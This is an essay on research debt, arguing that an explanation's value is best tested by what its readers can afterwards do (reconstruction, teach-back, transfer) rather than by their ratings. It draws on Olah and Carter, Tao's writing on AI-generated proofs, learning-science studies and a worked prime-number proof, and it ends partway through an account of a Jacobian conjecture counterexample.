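# Testing whether an explanation reduced research debt by what its readers can do

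## What is research debt, and when has an explanation reduced it?

Research debt is the extra work readers must do to understand a field when researchers publish ideas without digesting or explaining them well. A result can be new, correct and free to download, and still require weeks of work from every newcomer that a better explanation would have spared them. The term comes from *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay in the online journal Distill. The comparison is with programmers' "technical debt", which builds up when someone saves time now by writing software in a way that causes trouble later.

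They call the opposite of research debt distillation, which means reworking a research idea so that others can understand and use it with less effort. Machine-learning engineers separately use the word for training a small AI model on the outputs of a larger one. The expository sense has caught on in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend.

Many texts set out to distil research, but it is much less clear how to tell whether one has succeeded. Grateful readers are some evidence, and perhaps a large readership is too. But because research debt consists of work, a test should check whether readers can afterwards do something they could not do before, and whether learning to do it took less work than it would have from the original.

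### Olah and Carter's account

Interpretive labour is the effort of getting from a text to an understanding of it. A writer can do much of this work by making an idea easy to follow, or can do the minimum and leave the rest to readers. A text may have thousands of readers, and each of them has to repeat whatever work the writer left undone. Olah and Carter illustrate this with Olah's own blog. An average post had more than 100,000 readers, so they estimate that saving each reader one second would save about 30 hours in total (100,000 seconds is closer to 28 hours).

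They put the trade-off into symbols in a side note. Suppose that N researchers all want to follow one another's work. Each researcher's total effort is roughly a + bN, where a is the energy she spends explaining her own ideas and b is the energy she needs to understand one colleague's explanation. She writes up her ideas once, however many colleagues she has, but her reading grows with their number. If everyone spends more energy on explaining, b falls for everyone. In a group of ten, each person reads the other nine, which makes 90 readings in total. In a group of a hundred, the total is 9,900.

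When a field's literature grows too large to keep up with, researchers cope by specialising. On this account, the quality of explanation limits how large a field can grow before it splits into groups that no longer understand each other's work. Olah and Carter accept that a young idea can be in debt, just as an engineer's prototype can be rough, but they object that researchers usually publish the rough version and move on.

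Research debt comes partly from bad prose, but Olah and Carter also use the term for ideas that nobody has digested, or whose digested version nobody has made public. The idea may lack the right abstraction, a notation that makes the argument short, or a picture. Sometimes a few people in the field know a much better version but have never written it down, because journals tend not to publish it. A good explanation therefore often changes the idea, which Olah and Carter say can take as much effort and understanding as the discovery did. They conclude that the work requires people who know the subject deeply. If they are right, polishing the sentences of an undigested argument makes it more pleasant to read but reduces research debt very little.

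The essay does not propose a way to measure research debt. Its a and b stand for "energy", but it gives no unit or procedure for finding the value of either, and the second saved on each blog post is a supposition. Arguing that distillers should have careers and recognition hardly required a measurement, but one is needed to find out whether a particular explanation helped.

### Counting the hours

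The a + bN model becomes testable once somebody says what "understanding" is to mean in the case at hand. That takes a criterion: a task, fixed in advance, that a reader must perform to count as having understood. For a proof, the task might be to write out the central lemma and its proof on a blank sheet. Let t₀ be the hours a reader needs to reach the criterion without the explanation, working from the original paper and whatever else is around, and t₁ the hours a reader needs with it. Let E be the hours the writer spent, and N the number of readers. Without the explanation the readers together spend N × t₀ hours. With it they spend N × t₁, and the writer spends E. The reduction in research debt is the difference:

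**N(t₀ − t₁) − E**

Suppose 200 people in a field need a certain result, and each takes 40 hours to reach the criterion using the original paper. Someone spends 300 hours writing a better explanation, which cuts that time to 25 hours. The readers save 200 × 15 = 3,000 hours, so the field gains 2,700 hours after subtracting the writer's 300. The explanation breaks even at 20 readers. With only 15 readers, the field would have lost 75 hours overall, even though each of them would rightly have called the explanation a great help.

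The calculation is simple, but accurate values are hard to get, especially for t₀. No single reader can supply both times, because someone who has reached the criterion with one text cannot unlearn the material and start again with the other. The two times have to come from different people, who may differ in ability or background. Another difficulty is that some readers would have given up on the original. Suppose a reader who would have quit after ten hours spends 25 hours with the explanation and gains an understanding she would otherwise have lacked. The formula still credits the explanation with saving her 15 hours, though she has not literally saved them. This is reasonable if the formula is understood to measure the work a text requires of its reader, whether or not anyone would have done it.

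An explanation reduces research debt relative to a task, so a claim of reduced debt is hard to assess if it leaves out the task. The same text might cut the time readers need to state a theorem by two thirds without changing the time they need to adapt the proof.

Suppose instead that nobody fixes a criterion, and readers stop when they feel they have understood. The 200 readers stop after 25 hours with the new account and report that they understand it. With 25 hours as t₁, the formula again gives a saving of 2,700 hours. But if none of them could yet fill a blank sheet of paper, and each would need another 15 hours to do so, the true t₁ is 40. The readers have then saved nothing, and the field is 300 hours worse off. If half could fill the sheet at 25 hours and the other half needed 40, the average is 32.5 and the saving is 1,200 hours. The readers' reports would be the same in each case.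 The time it takes readers to feel they have understood is not t₁, so the calculated saving is only as reliable as the evidence that they reached the criterion.

An apparent distillation is a text that readers find clear but that leaves them no more able to use the idea than the source did. It may do more harm than a count of readers' hours would capture. Readers baffled by a bad paper usually know they are confused and ask someone, but an apparent distillation doesn't prompt them to ask, so they may build on the idea or explain it to others.

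### Why the question is pressing in 2026

For most of the history of mathematics, proofs were unlikely to arrive faster than people could absorb them, because the people absorbing them were also the only ones producing them. AI has changed that, and *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) gives a careful description of the consequences. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, assumes for the sake of argument that AI can do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics, then tries to write down what mathematicians want from solving problems.

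Tao's first attempt at a goal is to solve as many open problems as possible. That fails because it rewards wrong solutions, and any mathematician with a public email address receives a steady stream of those. So he adds verification, which software can increasingly do. This still allows for a long proof, certified correct, that nobody understands, not even the people who prompted the AI for it. Tao points to the Erdős problems database, a site that collects open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It already held dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of them, no expert had yet come forward to check and vouch for the argument, and in several cases the submitters had said they were unqualified to do so. He therefore adds exposition. A well-written proof may still go unread, so he adds acceptance by the community, meaning that other mathematicians digest the result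 and use it in their own work. The last step is what he calls canonicalisation, in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and enters the textbooks.

The chain has five stages: proof generation, verification, exposition, community acceptance, and textbook form. Tao observes that only proof generation was ever an explicit goal. He expects "proof indigestion" throughout the chain, with unverified proofs piling up, verified proofs waiting for a readable write-up, more readable papers than volunteer referees can handle, and too many accepted papers for anyone to work into definitive form. The backlog from exposition onward is research debt in Olah and Carter's sense. Tao ranks textbook form as the most valuable stage, which fits the view he quotes from the geometer William Thurston that mathematics succeeds when it helps people understand and think more clearly.

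Tao's essay, dated 18 August 2026, was conditional. Seven weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI released a large number of mathematical results from an internal model. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, does not give a total, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, counted 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, and He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, give the same counts of manuscripts and families. At the beginning of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented ten results.

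Leech and colleagues reviewed the October release four days after it came out. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems, and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent. For 42 per cent, there were complete proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. Three proofs had already been removed, and fourteen others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. So the second of Tao's stages was well under way, but the later ones had barely begun.

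By a rough estimate, these results would take far longer to understand than they took to produce. OpenAI puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, or some 1,100 hours for all 372. If one specialist studied each result and needed 40 hours to master it, the invented figure from the example above, the total would be nearly 15,000 hours. Forty hours is surely too low for many of them. One paper, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, runs to 199 pages. Another takes 62 pages to show that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that this argument rests on two other new results from the same release, so a reader has to understand all three papers to follow it fully.

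The release also came with little of the material that helps people digest a proof. Tao says that human authors can help readers by describing their insights and false starts, and that current AI tools are opaque about theirs. OpenAI supplied summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. According to Constantin, a human edited the zeta paper for readability. In November, He reported that mathematicians around the world were still trying to digest the papers, which he said ranged from wrong claims to work of the standard of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. OpenAI has promised to explain results better in future releases and to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI-produced results.

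AI could write the explanations as well. A person who spends 300 hours explaining a result needs 20 readers to justify the time. A model that produces an explanation in a few minutes brings E close to zero, so any real saving, even for a single reader, leaves the field better off. This is a strong argument for AI-written explanations, but it also means that their value depends almost entirely on t₁. When explanations took a long time to write, the effort at least discouraged people from producing ones that nobody needed. With E near zero, apparent distillations take as little effort to produce as real ones, and Tao fears that AI can polish a proof until its reader no longer sees where the difficulty lies. Telling real distillations from apparent ones then requires testing readers.

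### Four tests of what readers can do

Tao proposes a rule of thumb for authors that already has the form of such a test: if they cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on their result, they should not publish it, even with a formally verified proof. Readers can be given similar tests. Tests that stay close to the text take the least effort to run, and their results are fairly easy to trace back to what people read. Tests further from the text are closer to what researchers want members of their field to be able to do, but more things besides the explanation can affect the results.

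In reconstruction, the measure closest to the text, readers rebuild a derivation with the text out of sight. In a teach-back, they explain the idea in their own words to a listener who can ask questions, so they cannot rely on the text's order and phrasing. A transfer problem is one that the text did not solve but that its idea helps to solve. It may closely resemble the text's own case (near transfer) or not (far transfer). Time to contribution, the measure furthest from the text, is the time from a newcomer's start to their first work that the field accepts.

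## Why not simply ask readers whether the explanation was clear?

Asking readers whether an explanation was clear takes one line at the foot of the page, while any of these four tests requires somebody to recruit readers, set tasks and mark answers. But asking isn't enough, because readers who feel they have understood may not have. Psychologists and education researchers have often compared this feeling with test scores, and the two differ in ways that matter for research debt.

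### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the same effect, describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. After rating all 48 things, they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, in which each step had to cause the next. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth, because people believe they can explain a thing in more detail than they can.

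People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta). Someone who has forgotten a capital notices at once, but a mechanism has layers, and people who understand one layer tend to assume they understand those beneath it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Similarly, a reader who can state and apply a theorem may think she understands it without noticing that she can't explain why the proof needs its second hypothesis. Proofs are layered much like mechanisms, so the illusion is probably strong for them too, although Rozenblit and Keil studied household objects.

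Other researchers have since found the illusion in experts as well as novices, and in children. It seems to come partly from general confidence. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one phenomenon exposes the illusion even for an unrelated one, which suggests that people don't base their first ratings on a careful check of what they know about each phenomenon. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion may also arise because people count as their own whatever knowledge they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. If so, a reader with a chatbot open beside the paper can't judge well how much she has understood.

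People also overestimate how well they understand what they have just been taught. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, which reviews earlier research on learners, calls this "rather the rule than the exception".

### Taking fluency for learning

Readers cannot directly gauge how much they have learned, so they rely on cues such as how smoothly the explanation went. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact, spoke unclearly and lacked flow. Students who saw the poor speaker thought they would remember less, but both groups remembered the same amount.

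In Deslauriers and colleagues' own experiment, students felt they learned more from the method that taught them less. The experiment involved 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. For two classes in the twelfth week, the researchers split each course at random into two groups. In the class on static equilibrium, one group heard a lecture in which the instructor solved the sample problems, while the other group tried the problems in small teams before seeing the same solutions. The groups swapped methods for the class on fluids. Both methods used the same slides and handouts. One of the researchers wrote the tests, twelve multiple-choice questions per topic, from a list of learning objectives without seeing the teaching materials, and the instructors did not see the tests.

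Before each test, students said how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class." After trying the problems themselves, they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower than after a lecture, and scored 0.46 standard deviations higher. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.46 would lift a student from the middle of the lecture group to about the 68th percentile.)

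The study compared being told a solution with trying to find it first, and it shows that students mistook effort for a sign of failure. Of the 17 students the researchers interviewed, 15 found the group-work classes disjointed, and 14 spoke of frustration or confusion. After both kinds of class, students who called the instructor effective, by which they mostly meant clear, organised and smooth, also reported having learned more. The study doesn't show that polishing an explanation makes it worse, since the lecture and the group work contained the same explanations.

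Distillation is hard to judge by asking readers because it removes effort on purpose. Some of the effort of reading a bad paper is wasted, such as decoding clumsy notation, but some of it is how the reader comes to understand. Removing either kind makes the explanation feel easier, and readers are likely to be grateful in both cases.

Students do not always prefer the method that teaches them less. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, another randomised crossover trial, students felt they had learned more from the active sessions. The paper suggests that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better judges of their own learning. In the Harvard data, felt learning also tracked test scores more closely among students who already knew more physics. But in a survey in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of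 active learning instruction*, 67.5 per cent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 77 per cent in classes with little. Readers of research papers presumably resemble the medical students more than the Harvard ones. Even an accomplished mathematician, though, is a novice in most of mathematics, and a distillation is mainly for people who don't know the idea yet.

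### Proofs with a commentary

The closest of these cases to research debt comes from a university course in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Lara Alcock, a mathematics education researcher at Loughborough University in England, observed that lecturers explain proofs aloud but students usually leave with only the written lines. She built eight "e-Proofs" to preserve the explanations. Each showed a theorem and its proof on a series of screens that greyed out some parts, marked others with boxes and arrows, and offered a short audio commentary that students could replay. The 38 students who answered a survey, about a third of the class, liked the e-Proofs, giving them an average score of 25.5, where the most favourable possible was 32.

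In *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017) randomly assigned 21 students to study an e-Proof and 28 to study the same proof on paper, for 15 minutes each. Both groups then took an 18-point comprehension test, with a short version of the proof in front of them, and scored about the same. On a delayed test two weeks later, with the same questions, the average score had dropped by 1.3 points in the paper group and 2.8 points in the e-Proof group.

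To find out why, Roy and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 34 students as they read. People's eyes tend to rest longer on each spot when the material demands more processing. The average was about 300 milliseconds both for students reading an ordinary proof and for those listening to the e-Proof commentary, but 287 when students looked at an e-Proof with the sound off. Roy and colleagues suggest that having an explanation available led students to do less of the work themselves, so they connected the ideas less firmly to what they already knew. A gap of about 14 milliseconds is weak evidence for that explanation, but it fits the poorer retention.

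The retention result comes from one theorem and 49 students, who sat in different rooms according to their group. Roy and colleagues accept that this e-Proof may have been weak, or that e-Proofs might work better for revision than for a first reading. Still, Alcock designed the e-Proofs and co-wrote the paper that reports their failure, so bias in their favour is not a concern. Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, who are building a newer kind of interactive proof, cite e-Proofs in *Explorable Proofs* (2026) as a warning that students can like an aid that doesn't improve their understanding.

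Roy and colleagues do not think the students were wrong about their own experience, and the e-Proofs may well have made the proof easier to follow at the time. But the students were reporting only on effort. Measuring research debt also requires knowing whether they reached the criterion, which their answers did not indicate.

### Explanations that satisfy without informing

An explanation can also satisfy people when it contains nothing to understand. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some of the explanations were circular, only restating what they were meant to explain. One, on why certain sweets glow when broken, read: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." Another version added that charged leptons collide and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves,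 without explaining how crushing a sweet produces light. People found the version with jargon more satisfying, though no easier to understand. Adding jargon to a complete explanation did not make it more satisfying.

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that lay readers can see the gap in a circular explanation when it is in plain words, but assume that a technical term fills it. People did rate the jargon versions as having fewer gaps, even when the terms were invented, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", and so could not have taught them anything. The experiments used short texts and laypeople, but a newcomer to a research field is in much the same position when she meets a term that everyone around her seems to know.

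Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, added a test of performance. They asked 189 people, few of whom knew anything about the task, to choose the ages at which hypothetical Americans should start drawing their Social Security pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. A third saw only the answer. Another third also got an informative explanation from an "AI agent", for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. For the rest, the agent's explanation only restated the answer: "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The researchers had designed both kinds of explanation.

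On ten new cases without help, people who had read the informative explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those who had read the empty ones and 2.87 for those who had read none. The difference between the informative and empty groups was statistically significant, yet both were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Empty explanations like these would make a useful control in a trial of real ones.

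Some of the survey answers did correlate with performance. People who rated the practice session more highly made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), as did those who thought the explanations had helped more (−0.32). Correlations of that size account for 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in scores. Even these figures probably overstate how well ratings predict performance, because participants saw their error after each test case and filled in the survey at the end, so those who had seen themselves do well had good reason to say that the practice prepared them.

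### Summaries that readers rated alike

AI-written text has been fluent for years, so ratings might be especially unhelpful in judging it. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, using summaries of biomedical research for the public. They took 50 scientific abstracts, each with a human-written plain-language summary, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write six more summaries of each. They prompted it for simplicity in one summary, informativeness in another, coherence in a third, faithfulness to the source in a fourth, all of these in a fifth, and none in particular in the sixth.

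Guo and colleagues recruited 150 readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, excluding anyone with medical training or graduate courses in biology. For each summary, a reader answered three multiple-choice questions, on the study's motivation, methods and main results, and rated the text for simplicity and coherence. The summary then disappeared, and the reader wrote down what she remembered. Finally, she saw the summary beside the original abstract and rated how informative and faithful it was, and whether it supplied the background she needed. This produced 1,346 complete sets of answers.

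Readers rated the human and AI summaries about the same. None of the six AI versions scored significantly better than the human one on any quality, and only the version written to be informative scored significantly worse, on background. GPT-4's summaries were rated least simple when the prompt had asked for simplicity. All the AI versions scored better than the human one on three standard readability formulas, which estimate difficulty from features such as word and sentence length. But readers of the human summaries answered significantly more of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

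So the ratings showed a tie, the formulas favoured the AI summaries, and the comprehension questions favoured the human ones. But the comprehension result is less secure than it looks, because the summary was apparently still on the screen during the questions. The questions therefore partly measured how easily readers could look things up, which may have been easier in the human summaries because they were the shortest. A test taken without the explanation or an AI assistant at hand might have come out differently. The one task that readers did from memory showed no significant difference. (The paper's discussion says that recall favoured the human summaries, but its results section does not support this.) The memory task was also a crude measure, because Guo and colleagues scored it by how many words a reader's answer shared with the summary.

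Another AI model, Llama 3, wrote the questions and people checked them, but the paper does not make clear which text Llama worked from. If it was the human summary, the questions would naturally suit readers of that summary. If it was the abstract, which GPT-4 also worked from, any such advantage would have gone to the AI versions, and the human win would be more impressive. GPT-4 is also an old model now, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models explain.

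If the human advantage came entirely from the wording of the questions, the study would not show which summaries explained better. The ratings still could not show this either, because they would look the same whether or not the human texts were better.

### How much information is in a rating?

The same study also contains evidence in favour of ratings. Guo and colleagues found that higher ratings on each of the five qualities went with more correct answers, after allowing for differences between readers and between abstracts. The coefficients ran from 0.026 to 0.040 in the full set of responses. They ran from 0.037 for simplicity to 0.048 for faithfulness in a stricter set of 459 responses, from readers who had passed an attention check and taken neither unusually little nor unusually much time.

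A coefficient of 0.04 is small. If the accuracy score runs from 0 to 1, as it seems to, a rating one standard deviation higher went with about four more correct answers per hundred. That is detectable across hundreds of responses but too small to tell us much about any one reader. The coefficient also describes individual readings, and a reader who is paying attention may both enjoy a text more and answer more questions correctly. That would produce this link even if every version explained the study equally well. When Guo and colleagues compared the kinds of summary, the ratings did not show the difference that appeared in readers' answers.

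Guo and colleagues also tested ten automatic measures of text quality, which predicted comprehension about as well as the readers' opinions did. In the stricter set, only QAEval was a significant predictor, with a coefficient of 0.039. QAEval is itself a small comprehension test with a language model as the reader. It generates questions and answers from a reference text, then checks whether the model can find the answers in the summary. BLEU and ROUGE, two widely used scores that count the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference, had coefficients close to zero. In the full set, several more measures reached significance, including ROUGE, but QAEval still ranked highest.

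Ratings are more useful for finding where a text goes wrong. A reader who says she got lost at the fourth line of a proof shows the writer where to look. There is some reason to trust her, since Cruz and Lombrozo's lay readers could spot the gap in a circular explanation when no jargon hid it. A reader's report of confusion is therefore better evidence than a report of understanding. Writers should still be careful with such complaints, because the crux of an argument, the step that makes it work, is often the hardest passage to read. A writer who smooths over every passage that readers mark as difficult may remove the crux as well, which is close to what Tao fears AI will do to proofs.

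Ratings also help show whether people enjoy a text enough to keep reading it, which matters because an explanation can't save readers time if they all abandon it. But ratings can miss what readers skip. August, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Audience*, ran three experiments, each with about 200 people, using summaries of scientific papers at three levels of complexity. Readers who already knew something about the topic found the simplest summaries as engaging as the most complex ones, but skipped more of the simplest ones. They most often skipped the part about the study's limitations.

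Readers' ratings are a poor way to judge whether one explanation transfers more understanding than another. In the pension experiment, ratings were level although performance differed, and at Harvard they were higher for the method that taught less. Asking later helps. Cruz and Lombrozo found that people became less satisfied with jargon-filled circular explanations after trying to answer a follow-up question about them or to write an explanation of their own. A writer who wants more honest ratings can therefore have readers attempt their own explanation before they rate hers. Their attempts are also better evidence of what they understood than their ratings are.

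## Can readers rebuild the argument without the text?

In reconstruction, a reader puts the text away and rebuilds its argument. Markers can judge the result more reliably than a reader's opinion of the text, because a rebuilt argument either holds together or has a gap they can point to. But writing out a whole proof from memory is hard, and a reader who fails may still have understood much of it. Easier versions of the test help show how much.

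A short proof will serve as an example. Call a number triadic if it leaves remainder 3 on division by 4 (3, 7, 11, 15), and monadic if it leaves remainder 1 (1, 5, 9, 13). The claim is that infinitely many primes are triadic. Suppose there were only finitely many: 3, p₂, …, pₙ. Multiply them together without the 3, then multiply by 4 and add 3:

**M = 4p₂p₃…pₙ + 3**

None of p₂, …, pₙ divides M, because each leaves remainder 3. Nor does 3 divide M, because it doesn't divide 4p₂…pₙ. M is odd, so all its prime factors are monadic. A product of monadic numbers is monadic, since (4j + 1)(4k + 1) = 4(4jk + j + k) + 1, so M is monadic too. But M is triadic by construction, which is a contradiction. The key step is choosing M, and in particular leaving 3 out of the product, and the rest is fairly routine.

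### Five versions of the test

The easiest version is to show readers a step and ask whether it is right. Some of the steps have to be wrong, or readers could get full marks by agreeing with everything. An examiner might put the 3 back into the product and ask whether the proof still works. It doesn't, because 3 then divides M. Readers who notice this have followed the logic of that step, but they may have no idea how anyone would think of M. Guessing earns half marks on average, so it is better to give most of the credit for the reason.

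A harder version is to remove a step and ask readers to fill the gap, which shows whether they can supply a reason as well as recognise one. Removing the expansion of (4j + 1)(4k + 1) tests school algebra, while removing the definition of M tests the key step, although readers can see from the following lines what M has to do and work backwards. An answer that is true but too weak to support the next line deserves partial credit.

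Examiners can also shuffle the main steps and ask readers to put them in order. This tests whether readers see which steps depend on which. Readers can work out the order from words such as "thus" and "similarly", so examiners should remove these first. More than one order may be right. For example, the fact about products of monadic numbers can come at the start of the proof or just before it is needed. The fairest marking gives credit for placing a step after those it depends on, regardless of its exact position.

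Readers who start with a blank page have to produce the crux themselves. The blank page is the only version with no reminder on it that there is an M.

For a method or an algorithm, the equivalent test is to re-implement it in code. Even the proof about primes contains a method for finding a triadic prime that is missing from any given list. If the list is 3, 7, 11 and 19, M is 5,855, which is 5 × 1,171, and 1,171 is a new triadic prime. To write the program, the reader has to settle details that prose can leave vague, and an examiner can then run it on lists the reader hasn't seen. But the program may fail because the paper left out a setting that nobody could have guessed. That omission is still research debt, but the failure isn't evidence of how carefully the reader read.

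Partial credit should reflect the importance of each step. Suppose a marking key for the blank-page test gives one mark for assuming a finite list, four for a workable M, two for showing that no prime on the list divides it, two for the argument that M would be monadic, and one for the contradiction. A reader who remembers the general pattern and the algebra but not M gets four out of ten. With equal marks for the five parts, she would get three out of five, which looks like a pass. An examiner can also give her M, withhold its four marks, and let her continue, to find out whether she can use it. Because a reader could reach the minimum score without M, the crux of the proof, the criterion should require both.

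The key also has to allow for good answers that differ from the text. For example, a reader might use M = 4 × 3 × p₂…pₙ − 1, which is a triadic number that no prime on the list divides. Her proof is arguably neater than the original because she doesn't have to leave out the 3.

### Seven kinds of question

Questions about how an argument works fall between asking readers for a single step and asking them to rebuild the whole argument on a blank page. Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, sorted such questions into seven types and illustrated them with the proof about triadic primes. Three types are local, meaning a reader can answer them from one or two lines. The other four are holistic and concern the whole proof.

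| Type | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Local: meaning of terms and statements | What does it mean for a number to be triadic? | It has the form 4k + 3. |
| Local: logical status of statements and proof framework | Why assume that there are finitely many triadic primes? | To derive a contradiction from the assumption. |
| Local: justification of claims | Why does 3 not divide M? | It would then divide M − 3, which is 4p₂…pₙ. |
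| Holistic: summary through high-level ideas | How does the proof reach the conclusion that M is monadic? | M has no triadic prime factor and is odd, so it is a product of monadic primes. |
| Holistic: modular structure | Why include the part about products of monadic numbers? | Without it, monadic factors would not make M monadic. |
| Holistic: transfer of the method to another context | What would M be for primes of the form 6k + 5? | 6p₂…pₙ + 5, leaving 5 out of the product. |
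| Holistic: illustration with examples | What is M if 3, 7, 11 and 19 are the only triadic primes? | 5,855 |

The questions are not trivial, even for third-year students. The University of Edinburgh's *Proof comprehension questions* reports an average score of about 75 per cent when a lecturer used the model to write multiple-choice questions for a third-year analysis course.

A reader could answer the question about 6k + 5 by swapping 4 for 6 and 3 for 5, without understanding why the method works. Mejia-Ramos and colleagues suggest asking her to justify her M, or giving her an M that doesn't work and asking why the proof would fail. They also report that mathematicians mentioned two kinds of understanding missing from the education literature: recognising where a proof stops being routine, and knowing why the obvious approach fails. Both concern the crux, and a test of research explanations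 should include them.

### Same proof, different readers

Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, used the seven types to measure how much the way people read a proof affects what they understand. Their training, which took about 20 minutes, taught students to explain each line using earlier lines or things they already knew, and to distinguish this from paraphrasing the line or just saying that it made sense.

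The first experiment randomly assigned 76 mathematics students at Loughborough University to this training or to reading about the history of right-angled triangles. All of them then studied the proof about triadic primes, commented on it line by line, and answered fourteen questions, two of each type. Markers who did not know which group a student was in scored the answers out of 28. Trained students averaged 18.2 and the others 14.2, a difference of 0.95 standard deviations. For comparison, third-year students scored only 2.9 marks more than first-years.

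The comments help explain the gap. Trained students gave an average of 11.5 real explanations, against 5.8 in the other group. Although they understood more, they were less likely to remark on whether they understood a line.

A second experiment tracked students' eye movements and produced usable data from 28 of them. The trained group scored 7.56 out of 10 on a multiple-choice test and the control group 5.56. Trained students paused longer on each spot (301 milliseconds against 276) and moved their eyes between lines more often, presumably to look for connections. The third experiment gave students the training as a 15-minute booklet in a calculus lecture. Among the 107 students who attended both sessions, the trained group scored 0.41 standard deviations higher immediately afterward and 0.35 higher twenty days later.

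The later test used a different proof, so it shows that the reading habit lasted, but not that anyone remembered the first proof. In the first two experiments, students could look at the proof while they answered, so their answers measured comprehension. Asking them to rebuild the proof without the text might give different results.

Both groups read the same proofs, so the training improved scores without any change to the text. This makes research debt harder to measure, because in a trial comparing a new explanation with the original paper, readers of the new explanation could score higher just because only they were told to work through their text carefully. The result also suggests that writers could improve explanations by leaving some of the explaining to readers and telling them how to do it.

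Changing the text can also help with one type of question and hurt another. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) tested proofs laid out in levels, with the main ideas first and the details underneath. Readers of these proofs chose better summaries than readers of the ordinary version, but did slightly worse on justifying steps, transferring the method and applying it to examples. Hodds and colleagues, discussing an earlier report of this work, note that the losses were not statistically significant. In their own data, scores on the seven types rose and fell together closely enough to justify a single total. A single total may be fine for comparing readers, but when comparing texts it is safer to report each type as well, since a gain in one can hide a loss in another.

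### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture shows how different checking a result can be from rebuilding it. A polynomial map turns a list of numbers, such as (x, y, z), into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map is reversible nearby, meaning that no two points close to it go to the same place. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed as a question in 1939, was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the whole map.

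On 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample on X. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post, in which he thanks a friend for asking about the problem and Anthropic's model Claude Fable "for working during the world cup final". The map sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
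- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the other two points takes no longer. Checking that the determinant is −2 everywhere is more tedious by hand, but computer algebra does it at once. Since three points share an image, the map has no inverse, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions, though it is still open in two.

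Someone who has done these sums knows that the conjecture is false but not why. Written this way, the example looks like a miracle. The determinant could have had degree 18, so more than 1,300 coefficients had to vanish, but three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

### Tao's digestion

Two days after the announcement, Tao published a reconstruction, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog, What's new. It begins by multiplying two expressions in the variables s and t, a linear one, L = as + bt, and a quadratic one, Q = cs² + dst + et². Their product is a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any one of them can serve as L while the other two make up Q. So three different pairs (L, Q) have the same product, and the multiplication can't be reversed.

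It is too far from reversible, because multiplying L by any nonzero λ and dividing Q by λ leaves the product unchanged. To prevent this, Tao sets the resultant of L and Q, a²e − abd + b²c, equal to 1. The resultant is zero exactly when L and Q share a root. The scaling multiplies the resultant by λ, so only one choice of λ gives the value 1.

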